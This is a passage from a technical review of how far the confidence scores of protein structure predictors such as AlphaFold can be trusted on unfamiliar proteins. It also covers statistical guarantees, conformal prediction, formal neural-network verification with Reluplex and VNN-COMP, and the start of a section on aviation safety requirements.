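| 2 | Yes | 97% | 50% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 50% |
| 4 | No | 89% | 50% |
| 5 | No | 88% | 50% |
| 6 | No | 85% | 50% |

Score A ranks the predictions perfectly, with an AUC of 100%, but it is overconfident because it averages 92% when only half of the predictions are correct. Score B is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 50%, so it doesn't help in choosing between predictions. A biologist can use score A to pick the best three models, but would accept three wrong structures by trusting every prediction it scores above 80%.

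pLDDT estimates accuracy rather than a probability, so good calibration means that residues with a score of 80 have an average lDDT of about 80. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* calls pLDDT well calibrated, based on about 2.76 million residues from 10,215 recent PDB chains that AlphaFold2 had not trained on. But most new PDB chains are familiar, and the average can hide a large error on the rest. Suppose 95 of 100 proteins with a score of 90 are familiar and have a true average of 92, while the other five are unfamiliar and average 52. The overall average is exactly 90, and the calibration looks perfect.

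### Evidence that low scores are informative

CASP has described the accuracy estimates that come with models as consistently reliable. In *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, Fadini, Studer and Read (2025) compared pLDDT with the true lDDT for 54 entrants on 93 evaluation units. They measured the size of the difference because users interpret the values themselves, not just their order. They also assessed all five models of each target, since a poor model should have a low confidence score. Methods that used AlphaFold3's output did best, particularly those that used its per-atom pLDDT.

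Fadini and colleagues also tested whether the scores help laboratories solve structures. A crystallographer can fit a predicted model to X-ray data and give less weight to the parts with low pLDDT. AlphaFold3's scores were again the most useful. This is good evidence for ordinary single domains but weak evidence for orphan proteins, because CASP16 had few targets with shallow alignments.

In the worm survey, orphan proteins usually had low confidence scores. The networks' predicted structures tended to disagree where scores were low, which is some evidence that the warning was justified.

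Scores are also lower for sequences that nobody would expect to fold. Orr and Bateman generated 644 random sequences with the amino acid composition of real proteins and compared them with 644 real ones of similar length, leaving out proteins that seemed to be disordered. The real proteins had an average pLDDT of 89 with AlphaFold3, 86 with AlphaFold2 and 72 with ESMFold. The random sequences averaged 55, 54 and 42. Above 100 residues, a real protein scored higher than a random sequence more than 90% of the time with every network.

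A low score can also be a false alarm. About 6% of the real proteins scored 70 or below with AlphaFold3, compared with about a third with ESMFold. Discarding every ESMFold model that scores this low would exclude many real proteins, some of which ESMFold may have predicted correctly.

In the Mac1 study, the confidence scores of co-folding models separated right ligand poses from wrong ones with an AUC of about 75%, so a wrong pose scored higher than a right one in about a quarter of comparisons. The scores are useful for deciding which of several hundred poses to examine first, but they are not reliable enough to justify accepting a single pose without checking it.

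### Confident errors

AlphaFold3 can predict structure in protein regions that are actually disordered. According to EMBL-EBI's *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with*, these errors are quite rare and usually have a pLDDT confidence score well below 50. The false structure may look like an ordinary helix, whereas AlphaFold2 shows disordered regions as loose loops, so the low score is the main sign of the error.

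AlphaFold2 can make a wrong prediction without giving it a low confidence score. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) tried to count how often this happens in its models of human proteins. For each residue, they counted how many others lie within 10 Å, and how many neighbours each of those has. Their program, abstraqt, compares this pattern with those of 100,000 residues they had labelled as plausible or implausible, then averages the labels of the 100 most similar to give a plausibility score. A very long, curved helix scores low because its surroundings are unlike those in a compact protein, even though each turn looks normal.

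In 3,711 of 23,393 models (16%), at least a tenth of the residues had a pLDDT of 70 or more but an abstraqt score of 0.3 or less. In 480 models (2%), at least half did. Most of the residues on which the two scores disagreed were in long, bent helices.

These models are suspicious but not proven wrong. The implausible examples in abstraqt's training set include helices that a simple geometric rule had flagged in the same models of human proteins, so the program was bound to flag more like them. Sarti and Cazals acknowledge that the labels are inexact, so they report no error rate.

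They also compared the predictions with experimental evidence for 273 proteins that have no measured structure but do have regions shown to be disordered. Among models with certain packing patterns, AlphaFold2 gave secondary structure to as much as 80% of the disordered residues, mostly as long helices. Some disordered regions do form a helix when they bind to another protein, so a few of these predictions may be right in some circumstances. Conventional checks of bond angles and packing did not distinguish the suspicious models from models of genuinely disordered proteins.

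Confident errors also occur in repeated predictions of a single system. *Engineering conditional peptide self-assembly using AlphaFold* reports ten models of MAX-1, a short chain known to assemble into larger structures. Four models had high confidence, but only two of the ten were correct, so at least two of the confident ones were wrong. In Makhatadze's tests with charged residues inside proteins, all four networks overestimated their accuracy.

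Mutations that cause drug resistance are a more practical test, because laboratories have measured how they affect binding. *CONFIDE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) used Boltz-1 to model BTK, an enzyme that several leukaemia drugs block, in its normal form and with five such mutations. One mutation, A428D, puts a larger side chain at the entrance to the drug pocket, and in experiments the drug fenebrutinib does not detectably bind to this mutant. Boltz-1 nevertheless predicted a pose in which nothing obstructs the drug.

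Across the six forms of the enzyme, confidence was almost unrelated to how strongly fenebrutinib binds, with a rank correlation of 0.03. For another drug, pirtobrutinib, Boltz-1 did show the blocked entrance, and the correlation was 0.64. Six forms are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the A428D model is a clear example of a missed effect.

### Which unfamiliar inputs get low scores

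| Input | What happens to the score | Is there a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Worm orphans | Typically below 70 with all three networks | Usually |
| Random or spurious sequences above 100 residues | Mostly well below those of real proteins | Usually |
| Spurious sequences of up to 50 residues | Averages 81 with AlphaFold3 | Often not |
| Shortened myoglobin | 94.3 with AlphaFold2 | No |
| U1A with charged residues in its core | Too high with all four networks | No |
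| RfaH, which has two folds | High for the helical fold | No sign of the second fold |

The scores tend to drop when the sequence or alignment contains little that a network can use. They tend to stay high when a protein closely resembles one in the training data but differs in a way that changes its structure. One would expect this, because the confidence head works from the same internal numbers as the structure prediction. If those numbers don't reflect the effect of a missing helix or a buried charge, the head cannot detect it.

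Short sequences can get a high pLDDT simply by having plausible local structure. For very short chains, pTM, which estimates the accuracy of the whole fold, can provide a warning when pLDDT does not. Orr and Bateman found that spurious sequences under 20 residues had a pTM below 0.1 on its scale of 0 to 1, while their pLDDT with AlphaFold3 was above 80. But real proteins of this length may also get a low pTM, so a low score is weak evidence that a sequence is spurious.

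Averaging pLDDT over a whole protein can also hide a warning. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaFold/OpenFold prediction of experimentally unresolved proteins through novel metrics* found important differences between predictors in disordered and flexible regions that the average score did not reveal. It recommends looking at each residue's score.

Disagreement between several models of the same protein may also warn of failure. At CASP16, programs that judged a model by its similarity to others generally did best at estimating accuracy (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025, *Highlights of model quality assessment in CASP16*). The paper points out that ordinary users rarely have many independently made models to compare. This check also would not have exposed the failure on the shortened myoglobin, because three networks agreed on it.

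### CONFIDE: using the network's internal activity

Gao and colleagues tried to detect confident errors from the calculation that produces the structure. AlphaFold3's diffusion module has a series of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every residue. They average these lists over all residues to get one vector h for each layer, at the last step of noise removal. Their measure, CODE, compares the length of the path these vectors take with the direct distance from start to finish:

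CODE = (1/L) × Σ ‖hₗ₊₁ − hₗ‖ / ‖h_L − h₀‖

L is the number of layers. If the vectors move in a straight line, the step lengths add up to the direct distance and CODE is 1/L. A winding path gives a higher value, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a sign that the protein's chain is hard to fold.

As support, they report a rank correlation of −0.82 between CODE and measured folding speed, compared with 0.33 for pLDDT. They list 16 small proteins for this test, but their p-values correspond to a sample of 11. Even if the relationship is real, folding speed is different from prediction accuracy, since a slow-folding protein can be easy to predict.

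CONFIDE is a weighted sum of CODE and the network's ordinary confidence score, which is mostly pLDDT. The table shows how closely each score's ranking follows the RMSD, where 1 is a perfect match. The structures come from Boltz-1 because of licence restrictions on AlphaFold3. PROTACs and molecular glues are drugs that bring a target protein together with one that marks it for destruction. A PROTAC has two binding ends joined by a linker, while a molecular glue is a smaller molecule that makes the two proteins stick together.

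| Test set | Structures | Ordinary confidence | CONFIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular glue complexes | 33 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Flexible proteins | About 30 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| CASP15 targets | 66 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Recent PDB structures | 541 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| PROTAC complexes | 48 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Gao and colleagues did not test CONFIDE on data separate from the data they used to set its weights. For each task, they tried all 441 pairs of whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and kept the pair that gave the best correlation on that same task. Some of these pairs give CODE a weight of zero, which leaves the ordinary confidence score. CONFIDE therefore could not have done worse than ordinary confidence in this comparison, and its gains of 0.02 to 0.04 may come from the choice of weights.

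The gain on molecular glues is probably too large to explain this way, because only the ratio of the two weights affects the ranking. Many of Boltz-1's glue models contain atoms less than 1.5 Å apart, and CODE correlates more strongly with the number of these clashes than pLDDT does (0.36 against 0.18). But a user can count clashes directly. Gao and colleagues also ran Boltz-1 without alignments, so the benefit may differ in normal use.

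A better test would choose the weights on one set of complexes and keep them fixed for another, such as glues that bind to different proteins. Until someone does this, a user with a new kind of complex has no tested weights to apply. The BTK results have the same weakness. CONFIDE raised the correlation for fenebrutinib from 0.03 to 0.83, but this is weak evidence because the weights were adjustable and the test covered only six forms of the enzyme.

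### Recalibrating interface scores

Another remedy recalibrates the scores without changing the ranking. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, converted ipTM into the probability that an interface reaches a chosen DockQ, using the standard thresholds of 0.23 for acceptable, 0.49 for medium and 0.80 for high quality. ipTM cannot serve as this probability by itself, because a model has only one ipTM but is more likely to reach the acceptable threshold than the high-quality one.

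The method, isotonic regression, uses models whose true DockQ is known to estimate the success rate at each level of ipTM, requiring that the rate never fall as ipTM rises. Suppose four equally large groups of models, in order of rising ipTM, have success rates of 20%, 50%, 40% and 90%. The method merges the middle two and assigns 45% to both. It fits a separate curve for each DockQ threshold and needs no change to AlphaFold.

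For antibodies bound to their antigens, Sagadinov and colleagues fitted the curves to 269,105 AlphaFold3 models of 7,045 complexes and tested them on 1,257 complexes from a later period. They divided 1,922 general complexes into five groups and tested curves fitted to four of the groups on the fifth, repeating this for each group. They then applied the general curves, unchanged, to 304 complexes from the AlphaFold database. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated probability and observed success rate, in percentage points, after sorting the models into ten bins by stated probability.

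| Test data | DockQ threshold | AUC of ipTM | Error of raw ipTM | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later antibody complexes | 0.23 | 93% | 14.6 | 2.8 |
| Later antibody complexes | 0.49 | 94% | 19.1 | 1.4 |
| Later antibody complexes | 0.80 | 93% | 33.4 | 1.3 |
| General complexes | 0.23 | 89% | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| General complexes | 0.49 | 91% | 19.6 | 0.9 |
| General complexes | 0.80 | 88% | 44.3 | 1.2 |
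| AlphaFold database, general curves | 0.23 | 89% | 10.2 | 11.6 |
| AlphaFold database, general curves | 0.49 | 88% | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| AlphaFold database, general curves | 0.80 | 87% | 30.9 | 8.1 |

Raw ipTM ranks predictions well but is poorly calibrated, much like score A in the invented example. Recalibration removes nearly all of the calibration error on complexes of the kind used to fit it. On the database complexes, it increased the error at two of the three thresholds, although the ranking was still good.

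This experiment used test data that differed from the calibration data, a check that CONFIDE lacks, but the database complexes may be easier to predict. The general set excludes close relatives of the proteins that AlphaFold trained on, and Sagadinov and colleagues describe no such filter for the database set. If many of the database complexes resemble AlphaFold's training proteins, the experiment shows what happens when curves from less familiar complexes are applied to more familiar ones. A user with an unfamiliar complex has the opposite problem, and would be more likely to get probabilities that are too high.

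New curves fitted to some of the database complexes worked better. At the two lower thresholds, fitting to about 30 complexes with known structures was enough to give a lower calibration error than raw ipTM. At the highest threshold, where raw ipTM was furthest off, as few as five helped. For antibodies, 50 models were enough to improve calibration, and the benefit levelled off at about 500 to 1,000. Many of those models are of the same complexes, so there are fewer independent examples than models.

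The method never reverses the order of two scores, so a wrong interface with a high confidence score still ranks at least as high as a correct one with a lower score. The method can lower the probability for a whole group of models with similar scores, but it cannot identify which models in the group are wrong.

Researchers could fit pLDDT in the same way for orphan proteins, but suitable examples are scarce. AlphaFold2 had trained on most of the proteins in the orphan benchmarks, so curves fitted to them would probably be too optimistic. For newly emerged proteins, there are hardly any experimental results. Conformal prediction, which mathematically guarantees its stated error rates, also needs known structures for comparable proteins.

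## What can be proved about a network

Benchmarks and confidence scores estimate how often a network fails, and mathematics can sometimes provide a guarantee. A statistical guarantee limits the failure rate over inputs drawn at random from some population, while formal verification proves that a network's output satisfies a stated rule for every input in a region. Both depend on conditions that unfamiliar proteins tend to violate.

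### No failures in n tests

Suppose a network predicts the structures of n proteins and all n predictions agree with experiment. If the network's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, such a clean run has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is below 5% when

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) < ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so the condition becomes p > 3/n. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the tests would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. Statisticians therefore use 3/n as an upper limit on p with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley and apply it when n is above 30.

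If a network is tested on 300 proteins without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A single failure would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 tests without a failure, and demonstrating aviation's strictest failure-rate targets this way would take billions of flight hours without one.

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be much lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can mislead when people reuse them in later calculations. For example, a laboratory that multiplied 1% by 20,000 predictions would plan for 200 wrong structures, although the real number could be close to zero. The paper recommends starting with existing knowledge of the failure rate and updating it with the test results. Earlier benchmarks could provide this knowledge for a structure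 predictor, but only for proteins like those in the benchmarks.

The tests must also be independent. The 171 complexes of one viral protein in Runs N' Poses count as far fewer than 171 independent tests, because a network that gets one right will probably get most of the others right.

Above all, the limit applies only to proteins drawn the same way as the test proteins. Suppose the 300 proteins were a random sample of recent PDB entries and six of them were orphans. The limit for recent PDB entries as a whole is 1%. For orphans alone, n is 6, and solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 gives a limit of 39%. That limit covers only orphans whose structures a laboratory can solve. Nobody has measured any of the nematode orphans, so for them n is zero and the tests give no limit.

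### Error on a different population

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on a classifier's error in a new population, based partly on its error in an old one. A classifier gives one of two answers, so the theorem does not apply directly to a structure. It does apply to a rule such as "accept the model if its average pLDDT is above 70", which makes an error when it accepts a wrong model or rejects a right one. Let the old population be recent PDB proteins and the new one orphans. If h is the rule, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

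ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½D + 4√((2d log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ

ε is the error rate in each population, m is the number of proteins sampled from each, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the class of possible rules is. For rules that differ only in their pLDDT threshold, d is 1. The values in the table are invented, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| Term | Meaning | What it takes to estimate it | Value |
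|---|---|---|---|
| ε_old(h) | Error rate in the old population | Measured structures of old proteins | 0.10 |
| ½D | How differently the two populations are distributed, as far as rules of this class can detect | Scores for both populations, no measured structures | 0.55 |
| Square-root term | Allowance for estimating D from a sample | m, d and δ | 0.19 |
| λ | Lowest combined error of any single rule in the two populations | Measured structures from both populations | Unknown |

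The proof compares h with h*, the rule that has the lowest combined error. In the new population, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Counting disagreements doesn't require knowing the right answers, and their frequency can differ between the populations by at most ½D. In the old population, the rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound, where λ is the sum of h*'s two error rates.

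Two rules with different pLDDT thresholds give different results for the proteins that score between those thresholds, so ½D is the largest difference between the populations in the share of proteins within any one range of scores. In the example, 80% of PDB proteins and 25% of orphans score above 70, a difference of 0.55.

For richer classes of rules, Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating D by training a second classifier to tell old examples from new ones. If it misclassifies 45% of each group, ½D is about 1 − 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.10. If it misclassifies only 5% of each, ½D is about 0.90, and the bound is nearly useless. A database search finds relatives for most PDB proteins but not for orphans, so D will be large for a class of rules that can use this difference to tell them apart.

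The first three terms in the example add up to 0.84, so the rule's error rate on orphans is at most 84% plus λ. Even if λ is zero, this bound is too high to exclude failure, but it does not show that the rule fails.

λ is the term that nobody can estimate without labelled examples from the new population, which in this case means orphans with measured structures. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule works well in both populations. With pLDDT thresholds, that would require right models of orphans to score higher than wrong ones, at roughly the same threshold as for other proteins. There is too little experimental evidence to know whether they do.

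λ can also be large when the populations look identical. Suppose that shortened proteins, like the myoglobin with two missing helices, all had the same scores as their full-length versions. If the full-length models were all right and the shortened ones all wrong, D would be zero and λ would be 1. Every threshold that accepts the right models would accept the wrong ones too.

A more flexible class may contain a rule that works in both populations, which would lower λ, but flexibility raises the other terms. With a VC dimension of d = 1,000, the sampling allowance is 0.68 even for a million proteins from each population, and large neural networks normally have a far higher VC dimension. *Domain Adaptation*, which builds on an earlier version of this theory, extends this kind of bound to other measures of error, which could include errors in ångströms.

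Even a few labelled examples from the new population help. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that gives the new examples a weight of α and the old ones a weight of 1 − α. The possible harm from the mismatch between populations shrinks in proportion to 1 − α, but giving a few examples a large weight increases sampling error. Each new experimental structure of an orphan protein can therefore also help improve predictions for other orphans.

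### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any network, however the network works. It needs a calibration set of examples with known answers that the network has not trained on. Suppose a network's errors on nine such proteins, in ångströms and in order of size, are

0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.7, 4.1

If the next protein comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in this order. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so it is at most 4.1 Å with a probability of at least 90%. By the same reasoning, it is at most 2.7 Å with a probability of at least 80%. For n calibration examples and a permitted error rate of α, the limit is the calibration error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

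This guarantee holds on average over everything the source might supply, so, like the calibration of pLDDT, it can hold even when results are poor for a small group such as orphan proteins.

The argument also requires the ten proteins to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. If the calibration proteins have many relatives and the new protein has none, the new protein's error is more likely to be the largest, and the 90% guarantee no longer follows. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this is because the test example is not equally likely to be any one of the data points. Weighting each point by how much more common it is in the new population than in the old one can restore the guarantee.

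In the example, suppose only the two worst calibration proteins have shallow alignments, and such proteins get a weight of 5 in the new population while the others get 1. If the new protein also has a shallow alignment, the weights add up to 7 × 1 + 2 × 5 + 5 = 22. The calibration proteins account for 17 of the 22, or 77%, so the limit of 4.1 Å can be guaranteed at a level of 77% at most. To reach 90%, the repaired method has to give an infinite margin, which is valid but of little use to a biologist.

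The repair also needs the weights. If the calibration set comes from a population without orphans, no weight can make it represent them, because the ratio would have zero in the denominator. Three newer methods relax the requirements in different ways:

| Method | New populations it covers | Difficulty for orphans |
|---|---|---|
| *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) | All shifts in the inputs from a class chosen beforehand | The rate is no longer exact for rich classes of shifts, though the method can report the actual rate |
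| *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) | Shifts in both inputs and answers from a class chosen beforehand | Requires a fixed limit on the ratio between new and old populations |
| *CalPro* (2026) | Populations within a stated distance of the calibration data | Somebody has to know that orphans lie within that distance |

*CalPro* was designed for protein structures and is meant to cover changes in experimental method, resolution and protein family. It notes that the usual bounds for shifted data are vacuous for deep networks. Its own distance has much the same difficulty as λ: it compares inputs together with their answers, so one cannot check from sequences alone whether newly emerged proteins are close enough.

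### Can a program learn to detect unfamiliar inputs?

A network might do less harm on unfamiliar inputs if another program could detect them and raise an alarm. This detector usually trains only on familiar examples, because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar ones will be like. In 2022, Fang and colleagues examined whether a detector can learn the task at all. They count the task as learnable if, as the number of training examples grows, the detector approaches the best possible performance for every kind of unfamiliar input under consideration.

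Two hypothetical worlds with the same familiar proteins show why this can be impossible. In the first, the unfamiliar proteins are shortened versions of familiar ones and look almost the same. In the second, they resemble nothing familiar. The training data are identical, so the detector is the same in both worlds. If it ignores small differences, it misses the shortened proteins in the first world, but if it reacts to them, it needlessly flags ordinary variants in the second. More familiar examples do not help, because they contain no information about which world is real.

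*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a later paper on this theory, concludes that there may be no algorithm that works in all scenarios. It also identifies conditions under which detection is learnable, as measured by the detector's error rate and by how well it ranks unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

The negative results partly reflect a strict definition of learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of training examples must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may vary from case to case. Several problems that are not learnable under the uniform definition are learnable under the non-uniform one, but a user may not know how many examples a particular case requires.

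A search for homologs already detects orphan proteins fairly well, so biologists do not have to learn every detector from data. But networks do not necessarily predict unfamiliar proteins badly. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar sequences would flag designed proteins, which networks predict well, and miss the bad prediction for the shortened myoglobin.

### Checking every input with Reluplex

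Formal verification covers every input in a stated region, so its results don't depend on how someone sampled test inputs. A well-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks. Each took five numbers describing the positions and movements of the aircraft and an intruder, and scored five possible advisories, including "clear of conflict".

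*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks. For instance, a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never does so if the intruder is close and on a collision course. The paper also proved that small disturbances to certain inputs do not change the advisory.

Each network has 300 units called rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged (its active state) and turns a negative number into zero (its inactive state). The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a set of linear equations. A standard procedure, the simplex method, can then check whether those equations and a set of inequalities have a common solution.

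To prove a property, a verifier searches for a counterexample. For example, a tiny network might have one input x, two ReLUs a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output y = a − b. To prove that y stays below 1.1 for every x from 0 to 1, the verifier looks for an x in this range with y ≥ 1.1.

| State of a | State of b | Consequence | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | y = x, which is at most 1 | No |
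| Active | Active | x = 0, so y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Active | x = 0, so y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0, so y = 0 | No |

The four cases cover all of the infinitely many values of x in the range, which no one could test individually. But the number of cases doubles with each ReLU. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check.

Reluplex avoids splitting the problem into cases where possible. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, much as the simplex method repairs out-of-bounds values. When it has to split, it assumes a state for a ReLU and backtracks if that leads to a contradiction. In the tiny network, x is never negative, so b can only output zero and the verifier can drop it. Katz and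 colleagues found that they could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs in the ACAS Xu networks in a similar way.

### Why the problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For an NP-complete problem, one can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Here, a proposed solution is a setting of the ReLUs that leads to a counterexample, and one can check it by solving the linear equations.

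Finding one is hard because a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The task in 3-SAT is to set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition has a form like "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition holds if s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ is at least 1. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − s) is then 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A network can compute this for each condition and add up the results. A few more ReLUs can detect inputs other than 0 and 1. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only at 0 and 1. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach the number of conditions would therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

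NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases are much easier. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four programs solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### What size of network verifiers can handle

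The best programs in the competition calculate upper and lower bounds on each layer's values for the whole input region, rather than going through the cases as Reluplex did. They split the region or the state of a ReLU only where the bounds are too loose. The table gives some results for α,β-CROWN, the overall winner. A case in the table counts as solved if the program proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

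| Networks | Parameters | Property | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten rules about advisories | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions everywhere in the state space | 12 of 12 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to an image do not change its label | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | As for VGG16 | 123 of 200 |

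Verifying the ACAS Xu networks originally took from seconds to days per case, and some runs never finished. Three programs now solve every one of the 186 cases within about two minutes each. In 47 cases the result is a counterexample, an input for which the network violates the property being checked.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about a network. VGG16 is about 10,000 times larger than an ACAS Xu network, but the properties to be proved for it concern only small changes around known images. Safety certificates have to hold over the whole range of possible states, even though their networks have only a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

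The type of network also matters. Transformers compare parts of their input through attention, a calculation that is harder to bound than ReLUs. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of their cases. This probably understates its success on ordinary images, because the organisers had removed the easiest cases. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases. But the organisers had also removed most cases with known counterexamples, so false proofs could go unnoticed, and ACT gave some wrong answers in other tests.

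AlphaFold2 resembles the difficult networks more than the easy ones, because its 48 Evoformer blocks use attention and recycling repeats the whole calculation several times. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempted something closer to this scale with GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. For very small changes to GPT-2's internal representation of the input, the method certified the next predicted word in 40% of cases. These certificates are weaker than a proof because they rely on multiplying the error estimates by a safety factor that was checked only by testing. At a factor of 1.5 some certificates were wrong, and at 2.0, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no wrong ones.

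Verifiers can also contain mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) found faults in the design and code of earlier programs that certify networks. In a VNN-COMP test with deliberately hidden counterexamples, even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer. Many proofs assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one machine and not on another.

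### The missing specification

Verifying a structure predictor would require a specification as well as faster verifiers. A specification is a statement, made before testing, of the correct output for every permitted input. Engineers can write part of one for ACAS Xu from geometry, because they know that a distant intruder requires no turn. For a structure predictor, the correct output is the protein's real structure, which nobody knows for an unsolved protein.

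Some requirements are easy to state. If a network takes coordinates as input, rotating them should rotate its output in the same way, and designers can often guarantee this by how they build the layers. Bonds should have plausible lengths and atoms should not overlap, as the checks on ligand poses require. But a useless program could pass verification on all of these requirements by returning one long, neat helix for every sequence.

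A more demanding requirement is that small changes to a sequence should leave the predicted structure nearly unchanged. Alkhouri and colleagues used this standard for AlphaFold2 and proved that finding the smallest change that fools such a network is NP-complete. A protein of 100 residues has only 1,900 variants with one substitution, so one could run them all without a verifier. It has roughly 190 trillion variants with up to five substitutions, which is too many to run, so a proof would be useful.

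The requirement is sometimes false, as the four substitutions in U1A showed. One could exclude such exceptions from the specification, but only after an experiment had found them.

A specification could also cover the confidence score. For example, it could require a pLDDT below 70 for every protein without relatives. That would protect users from confident errors on orphans, but it would also reject good models of designed proteins, and it would not help with the shortened myoglobin, which has plenty of relatives. Narrower rules are possible, such as one for long proteins with a core made up largely of charged residues. But each would cover only one known kind of failure, and a specification is meant to cover unknown ones as well.

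### Could physics be the specification?

Proteins obey the laws of physics whether or not anyone has measured them, so those laws might replace the missing answers. The usual idea is that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, a quantity that combines the energy of an arrangement with the number of ways the atoms can achieve it. The specification would then require that no other shape of the same sequence has a lower free energy than the predicted one. This would rule out the neat helix for most sequences, which a rule about bond lengths does not.

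In one VNN-COMP benchmark, physics does serve as a specification. The networks predict solutions to a power-grid optimisation problem, and the verifier checks, among other things, that the power at each node balances and that no line carries more than its limit. The physical laws are explicit formulas that the researchers could add to the network as extra layers. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 cases, for networks with up to 680,000 parameters.

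But these formulas only establish that a solution is acceptable, within a tolerance. The power-grid test does not check whether it is the best one available. For a protein, the formulas correspond to the rules about bonds and overlapping atoms, and the best solution corresponds to the lowest free energy.

Checking that a predicted structure has the lowest free energy would require comparing it with every other shape the chain could take. Finding a shape with lower free energy would refute the prediction, but failing to find one would not prove it correct. Researchers also have to estimate free energy with long simulations, because it depends on the movements of the protein and the surrounding water and no simple formula gives it from the coordinates. To verify the whole network, they would have to repeat this check for every permitted sequence, and there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences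 for a chain of 100 residues.

The formulas that computers can handle are approximations, and they are sometimes wrong, as energy estimates were for the coding agents' models and for ATP in the phenylalanine-filled pocket. A network proved to agree with such a formula would have the same errors. If the network and the formula disagreed, it would take an experiment to be sure which was wrong.

The right answer also depends on conditions the sequence does not contain. RfaH has two folds, and disordered proteins have no single shape to specify. The specification could include temperature, acidity and binding partners, but for many newly discovered proteins nobody knows the partners.

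More accurate calculations may reduce some of these difficulties, particularly for small proteins that fold alone in water. Until then, physics is more useful for rejecting predictions than for confirming them. Two overlapping atoms show that a predicted structure is wrong, even if nobody has measured the real one.

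## How aviation verifies software and learned components

Researchers could prove properties of the ACAS Xu networks because engineers had written down what a collision-avoidance system should do. Aviation relies on such written requirements for all its safety-critical software. Its regulators are now working out how to approve components that learn their behaviour from examples instead.

### Hazards, severity and failure rates

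An aircraft manufacturer starts with a hazard analysis, which lists what each system does, how each function could fail and what the failure would do to the aircraft. Engineers treat the loss of a function separately from a wrong output without warning, which is often worse. For example, a pilot knows not to use an airspeed display that goes blank, but may trust one that reads 40 knots too high and slow down until the aircraft stalls.

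The severity of the effect determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the manufacturer must develop the software involved. European and US guidance for large aircraft uses these classes (the next part explains the last column):

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | MC/DC |
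| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | Decisions |
| Major | Some injuries, much higher crew workload | 1 in 100,000 | C | Statements |
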